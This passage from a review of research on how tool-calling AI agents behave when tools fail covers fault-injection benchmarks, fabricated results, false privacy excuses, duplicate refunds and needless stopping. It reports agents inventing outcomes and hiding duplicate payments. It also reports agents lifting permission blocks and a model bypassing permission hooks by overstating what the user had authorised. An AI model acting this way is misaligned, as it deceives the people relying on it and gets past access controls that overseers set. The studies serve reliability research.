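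If the agent reacts to the fault by making a call that isn't in AgentCheck's recording, that call goes to the live tool. The first run also makes real calls, so a shop would have to connect AgentCheck to a test copy of its payment service or pay out a real 60 euros each time.

AgentCheck includes 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Mazumder and Lia group the faults by how visible they are:

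| Group | Faults | Average passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, server error, permission denied, renamed field | 9.2 |
| Data quality | Out-of-date value, contradiction, answer to a different question, empty result | 4.8 |
| Security | Planted instruction, misleading tool description, false claim, request to send data out | 9.2 |

The averages cover the same five agents that mostly resisted misleading tool descriptions. The best, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, and the weakest, running Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. In one scenario the user asked for India's current population, and the changed reply contained the 2011 census figure, labeled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current. Kraishan found the same gap between announced and silent failures with different tasks and mostly different models, so the gap is probably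 not a quirk of either test.

AgentCheck can also test a fix by running the agent a third time against the same fault. Adding automatic retries raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The retries worked because AgentCheck breaks only one reply, so the next call reaches a working tool. They would not help if the service stayed down. Out-of-date values don't trigger a retry, and Llama passed 4 of those scenarios before the fix and 3 after.

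Small changes in these counts may be noise. In the main comparison, Llama passed 1 of the 10 scenarios where the tool returned an answer to a different question. It passed 3 of the 10 when they were repeated as a baseline for testing fixes. Mazumder and Lia also warn that a "fix confirmed" verdict covers one fault in one scenario and doesn't certify that the agent is safe.

### MCP-Injector: a fault mix from bug reports

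Test designers usually choose which faults to inject, so the mix may not resemble real tool failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) takes its faults from bug reports. Its program, MCP-Injector (October 2026), sits between the agent and its MCP servers. For each call, it reads the tool name and arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, passes on or changes the reply, and logs what it did. The agent and the servers need no changes.

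It can inject six types of fault:

| Fault | What the agent gets | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | A reply with about a third of its words replaced | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | No reply at all | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | A reply of the wrong type, such as a number where text belongs | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The correct reply, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
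| Minor mistake | A reply with small errors in a few words | 1.4% |

When MCP-Injector simulates an explicit error or a silent drop, it never forwards the call, so it doesn't test the case in which a refund goes through but the reply is lost.

To get the shares, Iannillo and colleagues collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. After filtering, 57,240 threads remained. GPT-4o sorted them by type of failure and by how long the failure lasted. Most, 42,411, described no failure, and others were too unclear to use, which left 13,824. Each combination of type and duration then got a weight equal to its share:

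```
weight = threads with this combination / 13,824

permanent explicit error:  9,075 / 13,824 = 65.6%
```

Permanent faults received 91.3% of the total weight, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%. Bug reports over-represent lasting faults, because people usually just retry after a single dropped connection but file a report when a tool is broken every day. The mix therefore reflects what people report rather than how often tools fail, so Iannillo and colleagues call it a stress profile.

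In MCP-Injector, a permanent fault affects every call from the moment it starts, and a transient fault affects a single call. An intermittent fault can occur over a window of about four calls on average, with at most a 10% chance of affecting each one.

The experiment used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each ran in three agent frameworks: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain, and a loop from the MCP-Bench test suite that makes a new plan each round. There were three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with it passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. Every combination ran on 25 tasks, three times each:

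```
2 models x 3 frameworks x 3 conditions x 25 tasks x 3 repeats = 1,350 runs
```

GPT-4o mini scored each completed run, and runs that didn't finish got zero. The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them, a drop of 60%. Among runs that finished in both conditions, the drop was 57%, so unfinished runs account for little of the decline.

The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one. It kept about the same share of its fault-free score and finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either model. Both models also come from one family and are far less capable than the current best, so the result doesn't show that fault tolerance stays the same as AI improves.

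The drop to 3.23 comes from an experiment that mostly measured what agents do when everything stays broken. MCP-Injector picked a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then hit every later call to every tool. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that struck were transient or intermittent, and in most runs the agent had no working tool from start to finish. AgentCheck, by contrast, breaks a single reply.

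With every tool broken, many tasks had no good answer, and agents lost points for saying so. In one run, the agent explained that it could not reach the map search tool, offered to try another way, and scored 0. In another, the agent converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't distinguish an agent that correctly reports a broken tool from one that failed to use it.

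The framework may matter more than model size. Scores fell least in LangChain, but the difference from the planning loop was barely significant. The planning loop also made more calls and so encountered more faults, 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 in LangChain.

Woo and colleagues offer stronger evidence that the software around the model makes a difference. They tested 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and varied how the harness presented the same error. When the harness repeated the error in a new user message, with a sentence of advice such as whether to retry, success rates on a set of announced faults rose by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Some of that gain comes from the advice itself, and there was no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks. A team that tests a model in one harness and deploys it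 in another should therefore repeat the test in the second.

### SSCBench: did the agent see the evidence in time?

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) argues that a tester can justifiably say an agent ignored evidence that something was wrong only if the agent had seen that evidence before it acted. Because an agent chooses which tools to call, two runs with the same fault can give it very different information.

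The main example is a customer who asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The tester suppresses the change but lets the tool reply "success". The agent can discover the problem by looking up the reservation, which still contains the old flight. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed before looking up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, receives the old flight details and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. A test that scores only the final claim would treat these runs as the same failure, although making the agent check before it reports would fix only the first.

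He and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on this fault and three others. In 101 of 141 runs with a suppressed flight change, the agent treated the change as done:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before relying on the change | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The agent eventually saw the contrary evidence in 44 of the 101 runs, but only 17 of those support the claim that it ignored evidence. In the other 84 of the 101 runs, the agent failed to check, and the customer would still arrive at the airport with the wrong ticket.

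DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both accepted the false success in every run, but DeepSeek never saw the unchanged reservation, while Terra saw it in 22 of 25 runs, usually too late. GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 runs and accepted the false success in one.

Whether agents check also depends on the tools. He and colleagues tested four of the models with and without a cue to read the reservation back after a change. Without the cue, the number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which it accepted the false success rose from 76 to all 115. A specific cue about what to reread seems to work much better than Kraishan's general instruction to check results, although the tasks and most of the models were different.

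Agents that saw the evidence late usually corrected their claims. By the end of the run, 26 of those 27 no longer claimed that the flight had changed. But correcting a claim doesn't undo what the agent did because of it, such as emailing a customer about a refund that never happened.

### What a test has to report

Studies should report the number of runs in which the fault reached the agent. In Kraishan's trials, a missing tool or renamed argument affected the agent only if it called that tool, which it did in 71% of the missing-tool trials and 74% of the renamed-argument trials. Kraishan excluded the rest, leaving 1,694 of the 1,920 trials for analysis. Iannillo and colleagues included all 450 of their fault runs in the analysis, even the 55 in which no fault occurred. Excluding those 55 would have increased the drop in score from 60% to 67%.

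A test should also include several runs without any fault. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the system in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so timeouts may have done no harm, even though just 59.6% of trials recovered after one. Only a missing tool clearly made things worse, with 39.9% recovering.

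If a language model scored the runs, the report needs to compare its verdicts with human judgements on the exact question being scored. He et al. gave one such judge a description of the injected fault and asked whether the agent had relied on the fault. Human reviewers found that the agent had not done so in 20 of the runs that received a verdict from the judge, and the judge was wrong on 16 of those 20. It seems to have detected a problem in the run and attributed it to the agent.

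Testers need more than a quality score to judge whether an agent is safe. For the refund, the tester should count the payments in the payment service's records, check that the shop's database agrees, and compare both with what the agent told the employee. An agent that pays nothing and reports the outage has failed at the task but left the shop safe. A judge that reads only the final message could give full marks to an agent that did harm by paying twice and reporting one refund. The tester should also report whether the task was still possible with the fault in place, since refusing is the right result only when it was not.

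Even a well-reported result may not carry over to other tests. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks covering three kinds of risk and found no evidence that the models' rankings agreed across benchmarks. They also catalogued 40 such benchmarks published up to early 2026. Only five used containerised or live systems, and none focused mainly on reliability under errors.

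## Do agents end safely when tools fail?

When a tool fails, an agent can find another way to finish the task, report that it couldn't, or make up a result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford of Carnegie Mellon University measured how often agents do each.

Their test environment, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools, including file access, a database and a command line. Each of its 30 tasks has a known correct answer and an alternative route to it. The researchers broke one chosen call per run, using nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of retries, and the other six faults never cleared. Four models, none among the current best, went through 2,100 runs with a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the correct one:

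| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one. MCP-Injector found no such advantage when it tested two OpenAI models. But a model that recovers often can still fabricate often. Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often.

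"Honest failure" is a generous label, because it includes runs in which the agent gave no answer. An employee who gets no reply about a refund hasn't been told anything false, but may not realise the customer is still waiting.

The results also depended on the fault:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
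| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Command failed | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

The 38.3% figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the reply already had only one row.

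Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data it does, but the fault type explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the rest presumably comes from the tasks and chance.

### A truncated list of orders

Suppose the employee asks the agent to refund everything a customer has returned. The database contains four returned orders, worth 160 euros, but its reply breaks off after two:

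```
status: ok
A-1042   returned   60 EUR
A-1055   returned   25 EUR
```

The agent refunds 85 euros and reports that the customer has all the money back. In one RetryRealistic run, an agent received only half of the rows, added those up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

The agent invented no figures and its arithmetic was right, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for what it did. But the employee still closes the case with 75 euros unpaid, and nothing in the agent's answer gives them a reason to check.

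Kaynar and colleagues call the cause silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data the first time it reads it and bases its answer on it. On faults that never cleared, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. If agents fabricated because they ran out of options after many failed retries, the first rate should be the higher one. When the data was partial or malformed, agents rarely repeated the call more than once. Repeating it would have returned the same faulty data, so retries are better read as a sign that an agent has noticed a problem than as a way to fix it.

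A further experiment kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same, and varied only the content of the reply:

| Reply | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 22.8% | 35.2% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 23.5% | 16.0% |

The study's best evidence that incomplete data causes fabrication comes from comparing runs where agents received partial data with runs where they received a plain refusal, since nothing else differed. More runs ended safely after a refusal, and nearly all of the extra safe endings were correct answers, because the agents looked for the data elsewhere. Honest failures hardly changed. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, while Llama 8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

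Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even larger difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. They forced the model to call a tool that returned only unusable replies. When the reply reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer, meaning an unsupported value or an invented reason for withholding one. When the reply had the status "ok" but the value was replaced with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. That count includes answers that only repeat the placeholder, which would confuse an employee more than mislead them.

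Truncated replies led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time in this test, which seems to contradict RetryRealistic. The results differ because the truncation removed different things. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the one value the user wanted, so the gap was obvious, whereas a shortened list of orders looks like a complete list of fewer orders.

### Instructions, reasoning and monitors

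Kaynar and colleagues tried several remedies on the same tasks. They also removed the models' step-by-step reasoning to find out how much it had been helping:

| Set-up | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated, partial data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning removed | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Standard agent | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor, code checks only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
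| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The honesty instruction was to report unavailable data and never make up a value. It worked best when the tool had explicitly reported the failure. After a permission denial, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. It didn't help with partial data, since an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

An agent that writes out its reasoning before answering may notice that a result looks incomplete and check it. Removing the reasoning step raised fabrication for every model and every fault, but the standard agents, which did reason, still fabricated in 38% of partial-data runs.

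The monitor is a second program built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. It also checks the final answer. Ordinary code searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and recomputes sums and averages. The model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

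An early version of the monitor only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. Using code for most of the checking made the monitor far more useful, but it made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, and Haiku's share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The refund of 85 euros would pass the code's checks because both amounts appear in the database's reply and 60 plus 25 is 85. The monitor starts reviewing steps only after an error, and a truncated list contains no error, so it never acted in 224 of 324 partial-data runs. A signed receipt wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the database did return those two orders.

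The missing information has to come from the tool. The shop's database could send the number of matching orders along with the list, and the harness could compare the two. If the count is four and the list has two rows, or if the count is missing, the harness would return an error instead of the list. Sethi and colleagues propose turning silent failures into announced ones in this way, and their results suggest it would work well, but neither study tested it.

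Sethi and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Adding an instruction to verify the result, without the status line, reduced them only to 6.5%. They attribute the difference to the line giving the model a permitted alternative to answering. That seems plausible, since none of the nine agent frameworks they audited told the model what to do when a tool fails.

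The harness can also check the line and hold back a refund if it reads FAILED. It should also hold back the refund if the line is missing, because answers without it were fabricated nearly half the time. But every tool reply in the test was unusable, so the results don't show how often a model would write FAILED after a usable one. The check also works only if the model notices the problem, so it would probably miss the shortened list of orders.

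### Failures presented as privacy rules

An agent can also decline to answer and give a false reason. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models) on routine office requests where the tools reported success but returned an empty, malformed or incomplete result.

With neutral instructions, agents blamed a policy that didn't exist in only 1 of 396 usable answers. After Singh added two sentences telling the model to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information, they did so in 15 of 380. For example, an agent asked for a patient's allergies answered that privacy and security protocols prevented access, when the tool had actually returned no usable data. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records and none involved financial or stock data.

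These models had been told to protect confidential information, so some may have applied a real instruction too broadly. Either way, if the shop's agent says that privacy rules prevent it from reading a customer's address, the employee will probably accept that, and nobody will repair the database. The harness can catch such answers by comparing them with the tool's reply. Somebody should investigate if the agent reports a restriction that no tool or policy check returned.

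Singh also reports that 56.6% of answers under neutral instructions were fabrications, but this figure includes answers such as "there is no profile data available" after an empty result. An empty list with a success code often does mean there are no records, and an agent can't tell when a lookup has failed instead unless the tool reports failures differently from empty results.

### Wrong results that look right

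A tool can also return an answer that is complete and well-formed but wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools and altered only the part of each result that mattered. In web search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In document summaries written by a sub-agent, they replaced a central claim with a false one. In results from a calculation tool, they scaled each number up or down by as much as a factor of two and reversed the sign in half the cases.

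| Tool | Agent used the false content | Same, where the model knew the right answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the fairer measure. An agent's own knowledge may be out of date, so trusting a search result over memory is often sensible, but giving up a correct sum is harder to defend.

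Some agents noticed the problem and passed on the wrong answer anyway. In the runs where two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88 to 96% of the time, and in most of those runs they wrote down the correct value. Across the search and calculation tests, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of answers with false content. Excluding one model, Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%.

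The source of a false result also affected whether agents accepted it. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of false calculations when they came from the tool but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The set-ups differed in other ways too, but the gap is so large that tests using pasted text are a poor way to predict how an agent will treat results from its tools.

More capable models did somewhat better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted roughly half of the plausible false search results. On questions they could answer unaided, they adopted 33 to 40%.

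Instructions helped a little here too. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut the adoption of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4% and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. Labelling search results as unreliable reduced adoption to 70.3%. Yang and colleagues also tried several kinds of extra training, which reduced adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points.

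The shop's agent is in a weaker position than these agents because it has no independent information about order A-1042. If the database shows that the customer paid 90 euros instead of 60, the agent can check that figure only against another record, such as the payment company's.

### When getting past a denial is a breach

Agents mostly ended honestly after a permission denial, but in the main experiment RetryRealistic also blocked them from changing file permissions. Kaynar and colleagues then lifted that block and repeated the 24 tasks that used permission denials. DeepSeek's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of Llama 8B, a less capable model, rose only from zero to 4.2%.

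The researchers call this self-remediation and count it as recovery. That is reasonable inside their sandbox, because they made the files unreadable to imitate a fault, not to restrict the agent's access.

When a company's system denies an agent access, someone has often blocked it on purpose. Suppose the support agent can't open a file of past refunds. Reopening the file would be a repair if a faulty update had closed it. But if an administrator closed it because it also contains bank details, reopening it would be a breach, even if the agent then issued the right refund. The agent may get the same error message in both cases, and being able to change a permission doesn't mean that anyone has authorised the change.

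The safe response is therefore to report the denial to someone who can find out why access is blocked. An agent could reasonably repair access itself if a person with authority over the file had made that part of the task and the harness recorded the change. A test should give full marks for getting past a denial only under conditions like these. Otherwise, it rewards agents for treating every denial as a fault.

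The experiment also suggests that the 78.1% rate of honest failure depended on the agent being unable to change the permissions. Once DeepSeek could change them, it mostly stopped reporting failure and got the answer. An organization that wants honest reports after a denial should make sure the agent can't alter its own access.

Agents also work around restrictions in real use, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token from an unrelated file. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases in the report had minimal real-world impact.

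### What the makers of stronger models report

Most of the models in these studies are well behind the current best. The companies that make the strongest models publish some tests of their own, but those tests are only partly comparable.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a test that uses two sets of 500 prompts to check whether a model claims to have tools it doesn't have or invents the content of missing inputs. On prompts that asked for an unavailable tool, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5%, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Roughly one failure in ten is not reassuring, because a tool that doesn't exist should be easier to notice than one that returns half a list.

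Later models seem to do better. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company now also tests models on impossible tasks, and that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits.

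According to the September card, Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use also found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission hooks, which are checks that run before an action. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorised. Bypassing a broken check in effect makes it fail open. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always with the aim of finishing the user's task.

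Behaviour in ordinary work can be less careful than test scores suggest. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June card, lists six recurring kinds of failure from 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. RetryRealistic found similar behaviour in much weaker models.

Models may also recognise a test. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The published card has little information on whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse. A staged tool failure may be fairly easy to recognise, so a shop should also review how its agent handles real outages.

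### The cost of stopping

An agent that refuses every refund is useless, but it would get a perfect score in a study that counts only fabrications, because it never fabricates a refund.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing tasks in pairs. The two versions of a task differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and stop in the other. For the refund, the pair might be the same request with the payment service working and with it broken. The agent scores only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always stops therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random between acting and stopping scores at most 25%.

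The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks covering eight reasons to stop, including missing information, conflicting evidence and tool failure. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop, so they more often acted when they should have stopped than stopped when they should have acted.

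Some models had the opposite problem when a tool failed:

| Model | Tool-failure pairs with both versions right | Stopped correctly, among pairs where it completed the working version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1% | 31.0% |

Whenever GPT-5.2 completed the working version of a task, it also stopped correctly in the broken version. Its score of 58.3% therefore means that it failed about 42% of the tasks when nothing was broken. The score doesn't distinguish needless refusals from failures on tasks that were too hard for the model.

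Liu and colleagues are stricter than RetryRealistic: they fail an agent that halts without explaining why, which happened in 17.8% of the runs where stopping was right. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. With a refund, an agent that acted this way would pay first and raise doubts afterwards, and an employee who believed it had held back might then pay again.

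Yang and colleagues instead measure excessive caution by how often agents answer correctly when the tool is right. Telling agents to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced how often they adopted false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The instruction's value depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the shop's database returns a wrong record once in ten thousand calls, an agent that needlessly doubts three good records in a hundred will cause far more trouble than it prevents.

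Needless stopping also affects current models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to its strongest public model, has advice for developers on turns that end before the work is done and on "caution that builds up".

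## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether an action took effect?

After some failures, an agent can't truthfully report either success or failure. Suppose the harness sends the 60-euro refund to the payment service and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived. The reply may have been lost after the service paid the customer. Or the request may still be in a queue and go through a minute later. The agent gets the same timeout message in all three cases.

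Assume that the payment service carries out every valid request it receives. The table gives the amount the customer ends up with:

| Agent's next step | Request never ran | Service paid, reply lost | Request still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | 60 euros | 120 euros | 120 euros |
| Look for the refund, send again if it isn't there | 60 euros | 60 euros | 120 euros |
| Wait first, then look and send again if needed | 60 euros | 60 euros | 60 euros if the request lands during the wait, otherwise 120 |
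| Stop | Nothing | 60 euros | 60 euros |
| Send again with the same idempotency key | 60 euros | 60 euros | 60 euros |

Sending the request again with the same idempotency key is the only step in the table that always gives the right result, because the key lets the service recognise a repeat and not carry it out twice. This works only if the service supports idempotency keys.

Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. If a payment service only refunds whole charges, it can reject a second request because there is nothing left to return. A partial refund lacks this protection. If the customer paid 200 euros and the shop owes 60, the service could accept two refunds of 60 because they total less than the charge.

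### Why checking first can fail

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that the natural strategy of checking whether an action took effect before sending it again can't always prevent duplicates. The proof applies to an action that takes effect each time it runs, at a service without idempotency keys. It compares a case where the request never runs with one where it runs δ seconds after the timeout.

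Suppose an agent always completes the refund in the first world, within T seconds of the timeout. Suppose also that a new refund takes λ seconds to appear in the payment service's records. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent pays twice in the second world:

1. In the first world, the customer gets the money only if the agent sends the request again, so the agent does this within T seconds.
2. In the second world, the original request has not run by then. Every look-up gives the same answer as in the first world.
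3. The agent has only those answers to go on, so it sends the request again in the second world too.
4. The original request then runs as well, and the customer gets 120 euros.

A more capable model would get the same answers from the same look-ups, so better reasoning doesn't help. The agent can avoid duplicate refunds by sometimes giving up, but then some customers never get their money.

The proof no longer applies if the payment company guarantees a maximum processing time. The agent can wait that long, plus the λ seconds the records need to catch up, and then look up the refund. According to Li, few services document such a limit. The proof also assumes that the agent learns about the refund only through replies and look-ups. A person at the payment company who can see queued requests has information the agent lacks.

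### Why one key is enough

Li's second proof shows that an agent can safely repeat a request with the same key until it gets a reply. Every copy carries that key, including the original that may still be in a queue, so at most one copy moves money. The agent keeps sending until the service confirms the refund, so at least one copy moves money, and the customer gets exactly 60 euros.

The second proof depends on several properties of the service:

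- It carries out each key at most once, even if two copies arrive at the same moment.
- It answers a repeat with the original result.
- If a request covers several items and breaks off halfway, a repeat continues from where it stopped.
- It remembers the key for as long as the agent might retry, and it eventually replies.

The agent must send the key with its first attempt, because a key added to the second attempt can't be matched to an original without one. The retry must also repeat the original arguments. In the convention Li tested, modelled on that of the payment company Stripe, a service rejects a known key that arrives with different arguments.

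Using a refund tool as an example, Munjal says in slides for an MCP developer conference that the server should save the key and the effect in one database transaction. If it paid first and crashed before saving the key, it would treat the retry as a new request and pay again. A tool server such as RefundTools can't include another company's payment in its own transaction, so it should pass the shop's key on to the payment company.

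### What LIMBO found

Li built a test environment called LIMBO to measure how often agents repeat an action by mistake. It simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and can inject twelve kinds of fault. A ledger records every effect, so the scoring doesn't need a language model. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it. The 25,930 runs covered nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These two are much closer to the current best than most models in the fabrication studies.

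The results below leave out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of its runs. The two weaker models are GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash:

| What happened to the write | Duplicates, six stronger models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the agent got a server error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | About 70% |
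| The network delivered it twice, with no error | 74% | 75% |

After a write timed out, the stronger models almost always checked whether it had taken effect before they repeated it. This prevented duplicates when the write had succeeded and only the reply was lost. When the write was still in progress, they checked, found nothing and sent it again. GPT-6 Astra did best on these late writes, with duplicates in 25% of runs, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

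All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a write that took effect late still caused a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose records lag by two or three minutes. They waited for the documented lag after the error, but the lag started only when the original write took effect.

A double delivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only an idempotency key sent with the first attempt can prevent the duplicate, which is why all the models did about equally badly.

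Stronger models also caused fewer duplicates with services that offered no way to look up past writes. Their duplicate rate was 13% with these services, compared with 28% with services that had up-to-date records and 31% with those whose records lagged. The agents asked a human operator in 87% of cases when they had no look-up, but when they had one, they relied on results that were sometimes out of date.

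The 56% is the chance of a duplicate once a request is already late, because LIMBO inserts faults on purpose. Nobody has measured how often requests to real payment services are late, so the figure can't be read as the share of real refunds that go wrong. The tasks also ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates of late writes rose from 58% to 71%, so an agent with ordinary instructions would probably do worse.

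### Agents use keys when they can

In LIMBO's normal set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed an idempotency key accepted one. Li then added key support to all eleven and changed nothing else. The four models in this test attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, without being told to, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted keys or changed them when retrying. In 432 cases, an agent repeated a late write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

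The harness should therefore create the key and keep it out of the model's control. If the model proposes an identical refund while the first one's outcome is unknown, the harness can treat it as a retry and attach the same key.

The harness can also make things worse, because many network libraries automatically repeat timed-out requests without informing the model. In LIMBO, adding such retries cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Automatic retries helped Llama 3.3 70B recover in AgentCheck's timeout tests, but those tests didn't count payments. A shop should turn off automatic retries for any write without a key.

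A safety message can also make duplicates more common. Li tested a program that told the model the program would run a check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator about late writes in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the program's check couldn't detect a request in progress either.

Agents rarely told anyone about a duplicate. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced one, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also left blank a field for listing actions with uncertain outcomes, so an employee would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

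### Waiting compared with keys

Li also tested programs that waited for a set time after the original request, looked for its effect, and allowed a retry only if they found none. In one version, late writes always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. The table gives the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once, with the average simulated length of a run:

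| Strategy | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
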